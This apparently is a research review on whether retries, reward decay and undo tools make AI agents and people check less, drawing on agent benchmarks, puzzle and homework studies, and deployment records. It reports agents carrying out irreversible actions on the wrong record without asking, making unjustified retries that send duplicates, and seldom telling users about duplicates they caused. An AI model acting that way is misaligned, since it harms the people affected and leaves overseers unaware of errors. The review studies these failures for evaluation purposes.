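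First attempts can improve even when the model is trained only on revisions. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*, taught a model to write code that reproduces a chart and to revise the code after seeing the chart it produces. In one stage of training, they sampled a single first attempt for each chart, generated several revisions of it, and trained the model only on the revisions. Its first attempts also improved. Skill at revising apparently carried over to writing the first attempt. The derivation leaves out this effect because it treats p₁ and p₂ as separate.

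A high correction rate does not by itself show that a method works well. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) compared several methods on mathematics problems and found that its own method made fewer corrections than some others but got more final answers right. A model may make many corrections because it makes many mistakes, or because training has taught it to change answers that were already right.

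### Why the results differ

The table compares first-attempt accuracy after training on several attempts with accuracy after training on one.

| Experiment | Information after a failure | Reward for a late success | First attempts: several-attempt against single-attempt training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, no decay | Diagnosis based on the correct query | Full, plus payment for improvement | 47.5% against 61.2% |
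| Zhang and colleagues, with decay | Diagnosis based on the correct query | Halved each turn, plus payment for improvement | 64.3% against 61.2% |
| Chung and colleagues | The answer is wrong | Full, or 0.5 less per failure | 45.4% against 43.5% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Try again | Decayed | Similar |
| Liu, Song and colleagues, no decay | The answer is wrong | Full | Lower |
| Liu, Song and colleagues, with decay | The answer is wrong | Decayed slowly | Lower, but by less |
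| Kumar and colleagues, SCoRe on MATH | None | Separate reward for each attempt | 60.0% against 61.8% |

The amount of help a model gets after a failure is plausibly part of the explanation, because help raises p₂. The model trained with SCoRe repaired 14.5% of its failures on MATH without help, and Chung's model repaired about 13% after being told its answer was wrong. In *MURPHY* (2025), a coding model trained on three rounds with feedback solved 45.5% of MBPP tasks in the first round and 61.1% by the third, so it repaired 29% of its failures. A diagnosis drawn from the correct query should raise the rate further, but Zhang's group did not publish a repair rate. Nobody has measured first attempts while varying the amount of help and keeping the reward the same, so this part of the explanation is untested.

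The evidence about the reward is better. Decay improved single-turn answers in both experiments that measured them after training with and without it. Giving each attempt its own reward goes further than decay, because it restores the multiplier to 1 whatever p₂ is. *MTDrive* (2026), which trains a model to plan a car's path over several turns, does this for a related reason. With one reward for the whole sequence, a poor first plan gets credit when the second plan succeeds, and the good second plan gets too little. SCoRe also separated the rewards, and its first attempts got little or no worse. No experiment has tested how much of the drop on database queries came from the reward for improvement. Repeating that training without the reward for improvement, once with decay and once without, would show this.

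Differences in problem difficulty could explain why the two experiments on the same 3-billion-parameter model disagree. GSM8K is easier than the MATH problems that Liu and Wang's group used, so a retry is more likely to succeed and a right first answer adds less reward. But the two groups also used different training algorithms and rewards, and neither tested its own method on the other's problems. If the chance of a successful retry is the main cause, the loss should be greatest on problems that a model usually gets right on a retry. None of the groups reported results separately for those problems.

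Model size has the least evidence behind it. The largest drop occurred in a 7-billion-parameter model, and the mixed mathematics results came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A larger model may make better use of a diagnosis. Zhang's group also trained a 14-billion-parameter model, but only with decay. All of these models are small or several generations old, so the size of the effect in a current leading model is unknown.

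### Charging for failures without charging for checks

Per-turn decay can penalize tool-using agents for checking, because a check can take a turn of its own. *ProCredit* (2026) shows that when an agent inserts a turn that leaves its surroundings unchanged, every later reward arrives one turn later and is multiplied by γ, regardless of what the agent did in that turn. Reading back the recipient list before sending the shop's email therefore reduces later rewards as much as doing nothing for a turn.

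Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.95 and the agent would succeed 90% of the time without checking. Checking is worthwhile only if it raises the success rate above 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%. With γ = 0.5, checking could never be worthwhile, because the success rate would have to exceed 180%. In *ProCredit*'s experiments, discounting led models to use fewer turns, and accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard tasks.

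The database and mathematics experiments avoided this problem because each turn ended in an answer. The model could think for any length of time within a turn, and the decay applied only to wrong answers. For the shop's agent, a trainer could get the same effect by reducing the reward after each failed submission instead of after each tool call. The agent could then read the recipient list without losing any reward, but would lose some if it sent the email to the wrong people.

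A trainer can also reward the check itself. In the full version of their method, Jiang and colleagues had the model judge its first answer and write a second only if it judged the first wrong. It earned one reward for a right answer and another for a right judgment, and neither reward counted towards an earlier turn. On MATH, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's final answers were right 65.2% of the time, compared with 64.0% when it always answered twice. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the figures were 36.7% and 35.4%, and its first answers improved from 33.3% to 35.1%. The gains are modest, and the method needs an answer key during training to score the judgments. But it trains a model to look for errors before it commits to an answer, whereas decay only increases the penalty for errors.

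## Tests of finished agents: do they check more when errors cost more?

GPT-5.6 Sol responded almost perfectly to the stated payoffs in Malenfant's game, but the prompt contained every number it needed. An agent doing real work has to estimate some of those numbers, most importantly how likely it is to be wrong.

### Paying to look inside a box

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) reduces the choice between verifying and acting to a guessing game. One of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. At each step the model can verify a box, which reveals whether the prize is inside, or commit to a box, which ends the game. Each verification multiplies the final reward by a discount γ, so with γ = 0.2, a single verification cuts the reward by four-fifths.

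Let q be the probability that the likeliest box holds the prize. Committing to that box is worth q. Verifying it first is worth

γ × [q + (1 − q)·V]

where V is the value of playing on with the other boxes if this one is empty. When only one box is left, V is 1.

Suppose the probabilities are 4% for box A, 68% for B and 28% for C, and γ is 0.2. Guessing B is worth 0.68. If the model verifies B first and finds it empty, the probability for C rises to 87.5%, and the model should then guess C without verifying it. Verifying B is therefore worth 0.2 × (0.68 + 0.32 × 0.875) = 0.192, so the model should guess B immediately. With γ = 0.9, verifying B is worth 0.87, so the model should verify first. The two options are equal at γ = 0.71, so verifying is worthwhile only if it reduces the prize by less than about 29%.

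Ding and colleagues gave 100 such games to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with discounts from 0 to 1.

| What the model had | Games played optimally | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither the probabilities nor time to reason | 11% | 0.441 |
| Time to reason | 23% | 0.476 |
| The probabilities | 20% | 0.436 |
| Both | 94% | 0.625 |
| (Perfect play) | 100% | 0.649 |

The 23% somewhat understates the model's performance, because perfect play uses probabilities that the model didn't have. In one published game with γ = 0.2, it assumed that the boxes were equally likely and calculated that guessing was worth 0.33 and verifying 0.13, so it guessed. Guessing is the right response when checking reduces the reward this much, but the model had no way to tell that B was the box to name. When it was given the probabilities but no time to reason, it did much worse on the same game. It verified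 A, the least likely box, then B, and then named C, when a right answer was worth only 0.04.

### Tests before running code

A second task from the same paper includes real retries. The model has to answer a question about a data file without knowing which character separates the columns, which quotation mark the file uses, or whether to skip the top row. It can run a test that reveals one of these format settings, or it can run code on its best guess and try again if that fails. Each test and each run of the code lowers the reward, and the prompt states by how much. The file's name contains clues, and for each setting the most likely option is right about 67% of the time.

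Suppose each test multiplies the reward by 0.8 and each run of the code multiplies it by 0.89, which is equivalent to half a test. Testing all three settings and then running the code earns 0.46. Running the code first, and testing the settings only if it fails, earns 0.56 on average, because the agent's guess at all three settings is right 30% of the time. If a run instead reduces the reward as much as four tests, a factor of 0.41, testing first earns 0.21 and running first earns 0.18. So an agent should run the code before testing when retries reduce the reward only slightly, and this does no harm here because the code only reads a file.

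In every task, Qwen3-8B tested before it first ran the code, whether the penalty for a run was half or four times the penalty for a test. Reinforcement learning with these penalties in the reward cut the average number of tests from 2.67 to 2.13 per task, but the trained model still always tested before running the code.

Ding and colleagues then gave the model estimated probabilities for each setting, which a small separate program worked out from the file's name. The model now sometimes ran the code without checking first, and did so more often when the penalty for a run was small. After training, this version earned an average reward of 0.268, against 0.259 for the model trained without the estimates. The gain was clear where the penalty for a run was no larger than for a test, and too small to distinguish from chance where it was two or four times as large. Accuracy was about the same,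 at 99.1% and 99.7%.

The model lacked an estimate of its own error rate, e in the decision rule. A third task, in which it could pay to look up the answer to a factual question, also suggests this. The model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points. When it had time to reason, it looked up 61% of the answers but responded only weakly to the price. Corrected confidence estimates made it respond much more strongly to the price but raised the average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293. All these results come from one model with 8 billion parameters, and a leading model may well judge its own accuracy better.

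### One record on the screen, two in the database

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests far more models, on tasks where a careless action would harm someone. In a typical task, a user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and two passengers have that name. The cancellation tool's description warns that the action is permanent. The researchers changed only what the search returned and recorded how often the agent went ahead without asking which passenger the user meant. Each model had 80 runs per condition, spread over 16 tasks.

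| Search result | 36 earlier models | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only one match exists | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Two exist, one shown, no sign of the other | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| Two exist, one shown with a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two exist, both shown | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the search gave a count of two, one read-only call would have shown the other reservation. The earlier models made that call in only 30% of runs, while the three newest made it every time. The earlier models went ahead in 8% of the runs where they had looked and in 74% of those where they hadn't. Part of that gap may arise because cautious models both look more and act less, but a gap of 48 percentage points remained when Zhao and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task.

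Earlier models also checked more often when the user had made a claim they could test. In another set of tasks, a user might write "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty", while the folder's record shows one item. The 27 models that reliably acted when such claims were true opened the dependent item in 42% of runs with the claim and 13% without it. They went ahead in 28% of runs with the claim and 67% without it. The newest models opened the item in at least 86% of runs and never acted on a false claim.

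Even the newest models need something to prompt them to check. In one simulated shop, the customer search showed only one of two customers with the same name and postcode. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol changed the wrong customer's account in 18 of 80 conversations.

One comparison suggests that the earlier models are poor judges of what can be undone. With both matches on the screen, they carried out the permanent action in 20% of runs. When the user asked them to email the record's details to an outside address, they sent one of the two records in 44% of runs, averaging the published rates, even though an email that exposes a stranger's travel plans can't be undone either. But only the permanent action's tool description warned about permanence, so the models may have been responding to the warning rather than the consequences.

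### The same action with an undo

For 13 of the earlier models, Zhao and colleagues repeated three conditions with a reversible action. They added to the tool's description that the user could undo the action at any time, and they gave the agent a tool for restoring the record. This is the closest existing test of whether reversibility itself changes how careful an agent is.

Two of the conditions made some models go ahead much more often. In one, the user asked for an unambiguous cancellation and then for the ambiguous one, and the search showed both matches. In the other, the search returned only the first match, as its description stated. Many models had almost always gone ahead even when the action was permanent, so an undo could hardly make them less careful. The table separates these models from the rest by their published rates for the permanent action.

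| Condition | Already acted in at least 94% of runs | Had room for a large rise | Rose by more than 20 points with an undo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two requests in one message, both matches shown | 4 models | 9 models | 4 models, by 21 to 44 points |
| First match only, limit described | 9 models | 4 models | 3 models, by 29 to 38 points |

So an undo made a large difference in about half of the cases where it could have. This is the strongest evidence measured on finished agents for the worry about easy retries, but it leaves three questions open.

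The check these agents dropped was asking the user a question. Another search could not have settled which Sophia Silva the user meant in either condition. In the remaining condition, with a count of two, the agent could have looked up the other record, but the published results cover only how often agents acted and what they told the user, not whether they looked less often. The comparison also changed the description and added a tool at the same time, so either could be responsible. None of the newest models were tested. When Opus 5.5 asked which of two reservations to cancel, one reason it gave was that "cancelling can't be undone". It might ask less if cancelling could be undone, although a model's stated reason is weak evidence of what it would do.

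As GoEX argues, going ahead with a reversible action can be sensible, provided the user finds out in time to reverse it. In these tests, users mostly wouldn't have found out in time. Twelve of the 13 models went ahead in at least some runs when the search gave a count of two matches, and 11 of those 12 mentioned the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

The undo made some agents less careful, but under the decision rule their mistakes can still be costly. Suppose the agent picks the wrong passenger half the time, and a user who isn't told about the other match doesn't notice. Then u is at most 0.5 for these 11 models. With the shop's costs of £2 for a retry and £100 for an error that nobody undoes, an uncaught error costs at least £51 on average, so a question that settles the matter saves at least £25.50.

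### Checks that can't find anything

An agent may also check a great deal for reasons unrelated to errors. In *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), five models ran a simulated laboratory search with a budget of 60 measurements. The candidates were four-letter strings representing protein variants. Each reading was slightly noisy, so a high value could reflect a good candidate or chance. The agent could spend each measurement on a new candidate or on re-testing an old one, and at the end it had to name the best. A re-test was therefore a check before the final choice, but it used a measurement that could have gone to a new candidate.

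The table shows the share of measurements that were re-tests and the true value of the final choice, for a generated set of candidates and for data from a real protein, GB1. The best possible value is 8.76 in both.

| | Generated: re-tests | Generated: final choice | GB1: re-tests | GB1: final choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
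| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| A simple fixed rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

On GB1 the best candidates differ so much that one reading is nearly always enough to rank them correctly, and the fixed rule hardly re-tests. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used over 90% of their budget on re-tests and tried an average of 2.4 and 3.9 different candidates, respectively. When Karim and Keon removed the noise on the generated set, so that a re-test could reveal nothing new, these two models and Opus 4.7 still used between half and nearly all of their measurements on re-tests.

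These models re-tested candidates because they had run out of new ones to propose, not out of caution. A tidy summary of past readings changed their re-testing by at most five percentage points, but a list of ten untried candidates reduced it sharply. On GB1, the list also raised the value of the final choices made by DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by more than 3 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem and re-tested too little. On the generated set, where a second reading is often worth having, in 78% of searches it had measured its final choice only once.

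The number of checks is therefore a poor measure of care. An experiment on retries has to count the checks that could have exposed the error.

### Retrying when the first attempt may have worked

An agent can also check before retrying. If the shop's mail server doesn't confirm the price email in time, retrying could send a duplicate, because the first message may still be in the queue or may have gone out but not yet appeared in the log.

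*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) counts a retry as justified if the agent has proof that the original attempt ended without effect and can't take effect later. A log with no trace of the message doesn't count as proof. A retry is also justified if it reuses the original request's idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeat and ignore it.

In their main test, the prompt explained all this and supplied the right key. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, two OpenAI models, used that key in all 40 decisions in every version of the prompt. Luna, a third OpenAI model, did the same until the researchers added one line with a second, useless key. Luna's results then depended on how that line described the second key.

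| Description of the useless key | Safe retry | Unjustified retry | Left unresolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (No second key) | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |

New phrasings gave a similar result. Luna retried safely in 113 of 120 decisions with a neutral label and in 27 of 120 with a label that described the useless key as a recovery key. The costs and the server's guarantees did not change.

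In another test the agent had no key and only a weak sign that the first attempt had failed, so no retry was justified. GPT-5.6 Terra retried in 93% of decisions and GPT-5.4 in 76%. The prompt didn't mention that a late success was possible, which makes the retries somewhat more understandable. Both models also retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list of options, which is harder to justify. Liu and colleagues had switched off the models' reasoning in these tests and allowed one decision per task, so an agent with time to reason might be more consistent.

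Results on longer tasks are mixed. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) found that leading models check before they retry when reading back the result can show what happened, and that weaker models don't. Reading back couldn't show this when the original request was still on its way. In those cases, according to Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol produced duplicates in 65% of Li's runs and GPT-6 Astra in 25%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. Agents seldom reported the duplicates they had caused, and the same failure to report made the undo dangerous in the reservation tasks.

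### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied only the number of retries an agent expects, or only whether it can undo an action. Bhatia and Neuman make a prediction but don't test it. Yu and colleagues compared agents with and without a rollback tool, but only the agents with the tool had instructions about it, including the advice that going back usually takes less effort than repairing a failed approach. Chung and colleagues announced the number of attempts but didn't compare first answers by that number.

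The experiment would be fairly easy to run. Suppose an agent changes prices in a copy of the shop's website, and a fifth of the requests contain a planted error that it could find by reading the supplier's price list. Every version has the same tasks, tools and feedback after a failure. In one pair of versions, the prompt offers either one attempt or five. The agent really gets those attempts, but the main comparison covers only what it does up to its first submission, when the two versions differ only in the number of attempts offered.

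Another set of versions varies whether prices can be restored after an error. Every agent gets a restore tool, so that all versions have the same tools. The tool's description lists what it covers, and only the entry for prices differs between versions. The prompt also states the costs from the shop's example: £1 for a check that finds 80% of errors, £2 for a retry and £100 for an error that nobody undoes.

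| What the agent is told | Value of the £1 check | Best response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody can undo a wrong price | £16.00 | Check |
| The shop notices and undoes 90% of wrong prices | £1.89 | Check |
| The shop notices and undoes every wrong price | £0.32 | Skip the check |

An agent that stops checking only when every error is undone saves effort harmlessly, but one that already stops when 90% of errors are undone has the fault that critics of cheap retries fear. Since Qwen3-8B responded to prices only when it also had probabilities, the agent should be told in half of the runs that a fifth of the requests are wrong. If it checks sensibly only in those runs, it can weigh costs but can't estimate its own error rate.

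The experimenter would mainly count checks that could have revealed the planted error and errors in the first submission. If checks fall and errors rise when the agent is allowed more attempts, retries have made it careless. If checks fall but errors don't rise, the agent has dropped checks that weren't finding anything. More errors with the same number of checks would suggest that the agent takes more risks, or reasons less carefully in ways that a log of tool calls doesn't capture. The experimenter would also need separate counts of refusals, questions to the user, and trial runs in a test copy, which are checks even when they fail. The experiment has to run without a wrapper that forces the agent to check, because that would hide the effect.

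Some runs should end with an email to customers after a series of price changes. If agents that can undo price changes also check the email less than agents that can't, the undo has made them careless about something it doesn't cover, as Bhatia and Neuman fear.

*RetryBench* suggests that tests should use several phrasings of each statement and shuffle the order of the options. The reservation tasks show that changing the stated limits has no visible effect on models that always check or never do. A pilot could be used to pick tasks on which each model checks about half the time. Even then, 80 runs per version would reliably detect only a change of about 22 percentage points or more. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would take about 385 runs per version.

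## Experiments on people: costly errors and extra attempts

Psychologists have run similar experiments on people since the 1990s. They vary the effort needed to make a move in a puzzle, or the time needed to undo one, and record whether people think more before they move. Education researchers have studied what students do with two, ten or ninety-nine tries at a homework problem. None of this shows how a language model behaves, since a model doesn't get tired of typing or bored by a delay. But it may be relevant to the human operators who decide how closely to check an agent's proposal before approving it.

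### Slower moves and slower undoing

The eight-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap in a three-by-three frame. The player slides one tile at a time into the gap until the tiles match a given pattern. Sliding a tile back undoes a move, so a player who just tries moves loses very little.

O'Hara and Payne (1999), in *Planning and the user interface*, predicted that people would plan more if each move took more time or effort. In one experiment, they locked the eight-puzzle for a short time after every move. In another, with a different puzzle, they made only the undo command harder to use, which is much like penalizing rollback. In both experiments, people planned more and solved the puzzle in fewer moves. A third experiment used a lockout in an office administration task and had the same result.

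The two psychologists had first found the effect a year earlier, by changing how people entered a move. People who typed out a command paused longer between moves and needed fewer of them than people who pressed a single key. When people thought aloud, those who typed commands also talked more about their plans. Chambers (2006), in *Interfaces to Encourage Look-ahead*, adds that they kept their advantage after switching to single keys.

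Gilmore, in *Interface Design*, had people solve eight-puzzles by clicking on the tiles. They averaged 93 moves per puzzle when the program responded after half a second, and 35 when it took 2.5 seconds. The gap was smaller for people who clicked on separate buttons beside the puzzle.

A delay makes each move more burdensome, but it also gives people time to think, which Gilmore mentions as another possible cause. The typing experiments make this extra time less likely to be the whole explanation, because someone busy typing a command has less opportunity to think about the next one.

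Waldron, Patrick and colleagues (2006), in *Planning with Information Access Costs in Mind*, measured checking more directly. They randomly assigned 72 students to versions of a puzzle in which players rearrange ten coloured blocks on a grid to match a target pattern. Half the students moved a block by pressing an arrow key, and the other half by typing a command such as "move_left_", which took about 2.5 seconds longer. An eye tracker recorded how often the students looked at the target.

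The students who typed looked at the target an average of 29 times per puzzle, compared with 19 for those who used arrow keys. The typing group also solved the puzzle in fewer moves (35.8 compared with 44.6) and wrongly declared a puzzle finished less often (0.09 times per puzzle compared with 0.16). So people checked less and made more mistakes when a wrong move took little effort.

Those mistakes did hardly any harm, though. Avoiding nine moves saves a student about 22 seconds of extra typing, but with arrow keys it saves only nine key presses. Under the decision rule, someone who can completely undo every error with almost no effort should plan less, and the students did. The players in all these experiments could reverse a wrong move, so the results show that people adjust their care to the consequences of an error, but not whether they do so correctly when an undo sometimes fails.

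Some evidence suggests that the habit persists after the conditions that produced it are gone. Gilmore later gave everyone two new puzzles, with the same interface and the same delay of just under a second for all participants. People who had practised with the slow program still needed fewer moves, even on a puzzle quite unlike the first. This somewhat supports Bhatia and Neuman's concern that easy rollback of some steps changes how people treat the others. But people may also have learned more about solving puzzles from the slow program, which would help them whether or not they had become more careful.

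### A cost on looking

In the same experiment, Waldron and colleagues varied how hard it was to see the target. A third of the students could see it all the time. For another third, grey masks covered both the target and the student's own blocks, and the student had to move the mouse over either one to uncover it. The last third had the masks and also had to wait 2.5 seconds for the target to appear. The table gives the averages per puzzle.

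| | Arrow keys | Typed commands | Target visible | Target masked | Target masked, with delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looks at the target | 19.1 | 28.9 | 49.4 | 21.2 | 5.3 |
| Moves | 44.6 | 35.8 | 38.0 | 40.2 | 42.4 |
| Puzzles wrongly declared finished | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

A delay of about the same length thus had opposite effects depending on where it fell. Students checked more and made fewer errors when their moves were delayed, but checked far less and tried to work from memory when the delay was on looking at the target. Students whose looks were delayed made almost nine moves per look, and wrongly claimed to have finished three times as often as students who could always see the target.

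The delay did not increase the number of moves in every version of the task. In *The influence of goal-state access cost on planning during problem solving*, Waldron, Patrick and Duggan (2011) gave 36 students a similar block puzzle. The delay again made them look less often and plan more before they started moving, but the number of moves stayed the same. It also stayed the same for another 36 students in a harder version modelled on the eight-puzzle.

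Two differences between the studies could explain this. In 2011 the students' own blocks were always visible, so students could compare them with the target whenever they uncovered it, while the masks in 2006 let students see only one of the two at a time. The 2011 groups were also half the size, which makes an 11% increase easier to miss.

Morgan and Patrick found in *Paying the price works* that making people wait to look at information can even help them. Their 36 students solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks of different sizes between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Each problem took at least 15 moves. Students who had to wait 2.5 seconds to see the goal needed 18.2 moves on average, compared with 22.7 for students who could always see it. They solved half of the problems in the minimum number of moves, compared with 13% for the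 others. The students who had to wait also thought for longer before their first move, but both groups took about the same total time.

Morgan and Patrick chose this puzzle, which has only four disks, because its goal is easy to remember. Students in the delay condition looked at the goal about one and a half times per problem. The delay made them study it properly once, but one careful look wasn't enough for the task with ten coloured blocks.

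The same could apply to an operator who has to open another screen to compare an agent's proposed prices with the supplier's list. The extra step may do no harm when there is only one price, and may even make the operator read more carefully, but with forty prices the operator is likely to rely on memory and miss some errors. A language model keeps what it has read in its context, so the memory explanation doesn't apply to agents, though per-turn decay can also penalize checking.

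### Telling people that mistakes don't matter

A retry can also change behaviour just because people know that errors have no consequences. van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf, in *The role of interface style in planning during problem solving*, came close to testing this. Their 32 students had to move coloured balls between boxes without knowing all the rules. The researchers told half the students to be as fast as possible and that mistakes were not a problem, and told the other half to think hard and plan carefully.

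The program let 16 of the students attempt illegal moves but didn't carry out those moves. On the first version of the puzzle, students told that mistakes were not a problem attempted an average of 164 illegal moves, and those advised to plan attempted 82. The difference disappeared on later versions. The averages are imprecise because each group had only eight students. The group told that mistakes were not a problem was also asked to work quickly, which could have caused the extra errors by itself.

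The extra errors did no visible harm. The instruction made no difference to how many puzzles students solved, how long they took or how many of the rules they knew afterward. An illegal move did nothing except reveal that it was illegal, so students could learn a rule by trying one without penalty.

The other 16 students had a program that prevented illegal moves by greying them out. They later answered an average of only 1.0 of three questions about the rules correctly, compared with 1.95 for students who could try illegal moves. This is a reason to let people make errors in a test copy, where the errors do no harm, before they supervise an agent that can do real damage.

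Giving people a reason to plan works better than requiring them to. Chambers had one group enter at least three moves at a time in the eight-puzzle, while another entered one at a time. Over six puzzles, the first group did no better overall, and it did worse on the first puzzle. People required to enter three moves could still enter three bad ones. In later experiments, Chambers rewarded people with points for planning further ahead, and they solved puzzles more efficiently than a comparison group without taking more time.

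### More tries at homework

The puzzle experiments varied the penalty for an error but did not limit the number of attempts. Online homework is a closer comparison to a retry limit, because teachers choose how many times a student may answer the same problem.

Kortemeyer (2014), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Granting Multiple Tries for Online Homework*, compared four terms of an introductory physics course at Michigan State University. Each term had over 200 problems, most with numerical answers, such as a speed or a force. Students learned at once whether an answer was right, and there was no penalty for a wrong one.

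| Tries allowed | Problems solved | Given up | Out of tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 98.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 12 | 96.2% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 97.0% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| 99 | 91.8% | 8.2% | 0.0% |

Students with 99 tries solved the fewest problems, and Kortemeyer concludes that unlimited tries are a mistake and that ten seems reasonable. But different instructors taught the course in different terms, and students were not randomly assigned to a limit. The number of problems solved also didn't fall steadily as the limit rose, since students solved more with 20 tries than with 12. Most of the evidence against a high limit therefore comes from one term with one instructor, who may have differed from the others in many ways.

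Kortemeyer also argues that students learned nothing from their failed tries. After the first one or two tries, the number of problems solved on each further try fell exponentially, as it would if the chance of success stayed constant. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Stroebl and colleagues found with language models, the easy problems are solved first, so a student on the eighth try is probably facing a hard one. If students had learned nothing, their success rate should have fallen. A constant rate suggests that they learned enough to offset the greater difficulty of the remaining problems.

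A similar problem affects the finding that each try was less likely to succeed when students had more of them. Kortemeyer infers the chance of success from how quickly the number of solved problems declines between tries. Suppose that on each try students solve a share s of the remaining problems and give up on a share a. The number left is then multiplied by

1 − s − a

after every try, and the number solved on the next try shrinks by the same factor. A slower decline could mean that students solved fewer problems per try, but also that they were less ready to give up.

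The evidence on first tries is more direct. Many students admitted to guessing, and submissions were often only a few seconds apart. *Extending Item Response Theory to Online Homework* (2014) estimates that about half of first attempts were wasted, and 25–35% of later ones. These can't all have been random guesses, because a random number would almost never be right. Kortemeyer therefore suggests that students were often following hunches or putting numbers into one formula after another. Some quick resubmissions may also have been corrections of a wrong unit or a missing minus sign.

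The same limit on retries can encourage some people to guess and others to experiment. In a physics course, men more often tried to answer at once, while women more often talked to classmates or teaching assistants first. More men than women said they used the extra tries to enter "random stuff", while more women said the tries let them explore their own approach without worrying about their grade.

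Ability made less difference. When Kortemeyer divided students by their exam results, the higher-scoring half solved more problems on the first tries, but both halves did about equally well on later tries.

### Throwaway first attempts

Some students go further and deliberately waste an attempt. Brazhkin and Strakos (2023) review several such cases in *Student preferences for multiple attempts and feedback on online quantitative assessments*. In an operations management course, Yourstone and colleagues (2010) found that students with two attempts did better than students with four. Some students with three or more attempts "burned" the first by submitting blank or random answers, because the system then showed them the solutions.

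Like the exploratory database query, such an attempt provides information for the next one. Whether that is harmful depends on what the attempts are for. A shop that only wants the right delivery charge would benefit from seeing the answer without penalty, but a student who copies the solution misses the practice the homework was meant to provide.

Rhodes and Sarbaum (2015) compared one homework attempt with two in introductory macroeconomics. Students with two attempts were more likely to guess and seemed to spend less time on the work. They scored higher on homework but no better or worse on the final exam. Orchard (2016) found that operations management students with one attempt outperformed those with two.

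Brazhkin and Strakos point out that researchers usually do such studies while teaching a course, without designing them in advance as experiments. Differences between classes could therefore explain some of the results, so these studies are weaker evidence than the puzzle studies with random assignment, even though homework is more like ordinary work than puzzles are.

Other courses have had better results. Faulconer and Griffith (2023), in *Feedforward With Multiple Attempts*, studied online science courses in which students could take each quiz twice and keep the higher score. After the first attempt, students received advice about their mistakes but not the correct answers, and the second attempt had new questions. Of 1,617 second attempts, 73% scored higher than the first, and the average gain was about 10 points out of 100. The data showed no clear sign of throwaway attempts. An earlier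 study of chemistry courses by Faulconer and colleagues (2021) found no evidence of them either.

The gain of 10 points probably overstates the benefit. Students were more likely to retake a quiz after a bad result, and some of those results were bad luck that a second attempt would have corrected anyway. The study also had no comparison group limited to one attempt. Students who used both attempts had almost the same final scores as those who used one (79.9% and 79.1%). The absence of throwaway attempts makes sense, because students who submitted blank answers didn't get the solutions, and the second attempt had different questions.

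Robbins (2021) allowed unlimited attempts at quizzes in a statistics course for business students, but based the grade on the average of all attempts. A student who submits a blank quiz and then gets everything right scores 50% under this rule, compared with 100% if only the best attempt counts. Students took an average of 2.56 attempts, and their scores and completion times improved with repetition.

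Averaging removes the reward for a blank first attempt, but it also lowers the grade of a student who makes an honest first attempt and learns from it. This penalty could reduce the benefits of extra tries. Some students valued the freedom to explore, and Kortemeyer notes that extra tries may also prevent copying, because a student with tries left has less reason to take someone else's answer. Faulconer and Griffith withheld the solutions and changed the questions, which makes a blank attempt nearly useless without penalizing an honest one.

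## Records of deployed agents and their operators

People in the puzzle experiments planned less when a wrong move took little effort. Operators of coding agents are in a similar position because version control can undo most of what their agents write. The companies that sell agents keep records of how closely operators supervise the agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two such records, one of Claude Code sessions and the other a random sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

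### How many actions are irreversible

Only 0.8% of the sampled actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. A Claude model classified each action from the surrounding text. It sometimes labeled actions as involving a person when they did not, so the last two figures are upper limits.

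The 0.8% is a share of actions, and many tasks take dozens of actions. If every task took 100 actions, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of tasks would include at least one irreversible action. The real share is probably lower, because irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain jobs, such as answering customers. But the sample gives extra weight to long software tasks with many repeated file edits, which probably makes irreversible actions look rarer than they are in other work.

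Operators can easily neglect irreversible actions when they are this rare. On the shop's figures, if 0.8% of actions can never be undone and the rest always can, a check that costs £1 is worth £0.45 on average, so an operator with a single rule for all actions would always skip it.

### Automatic approval and interruption

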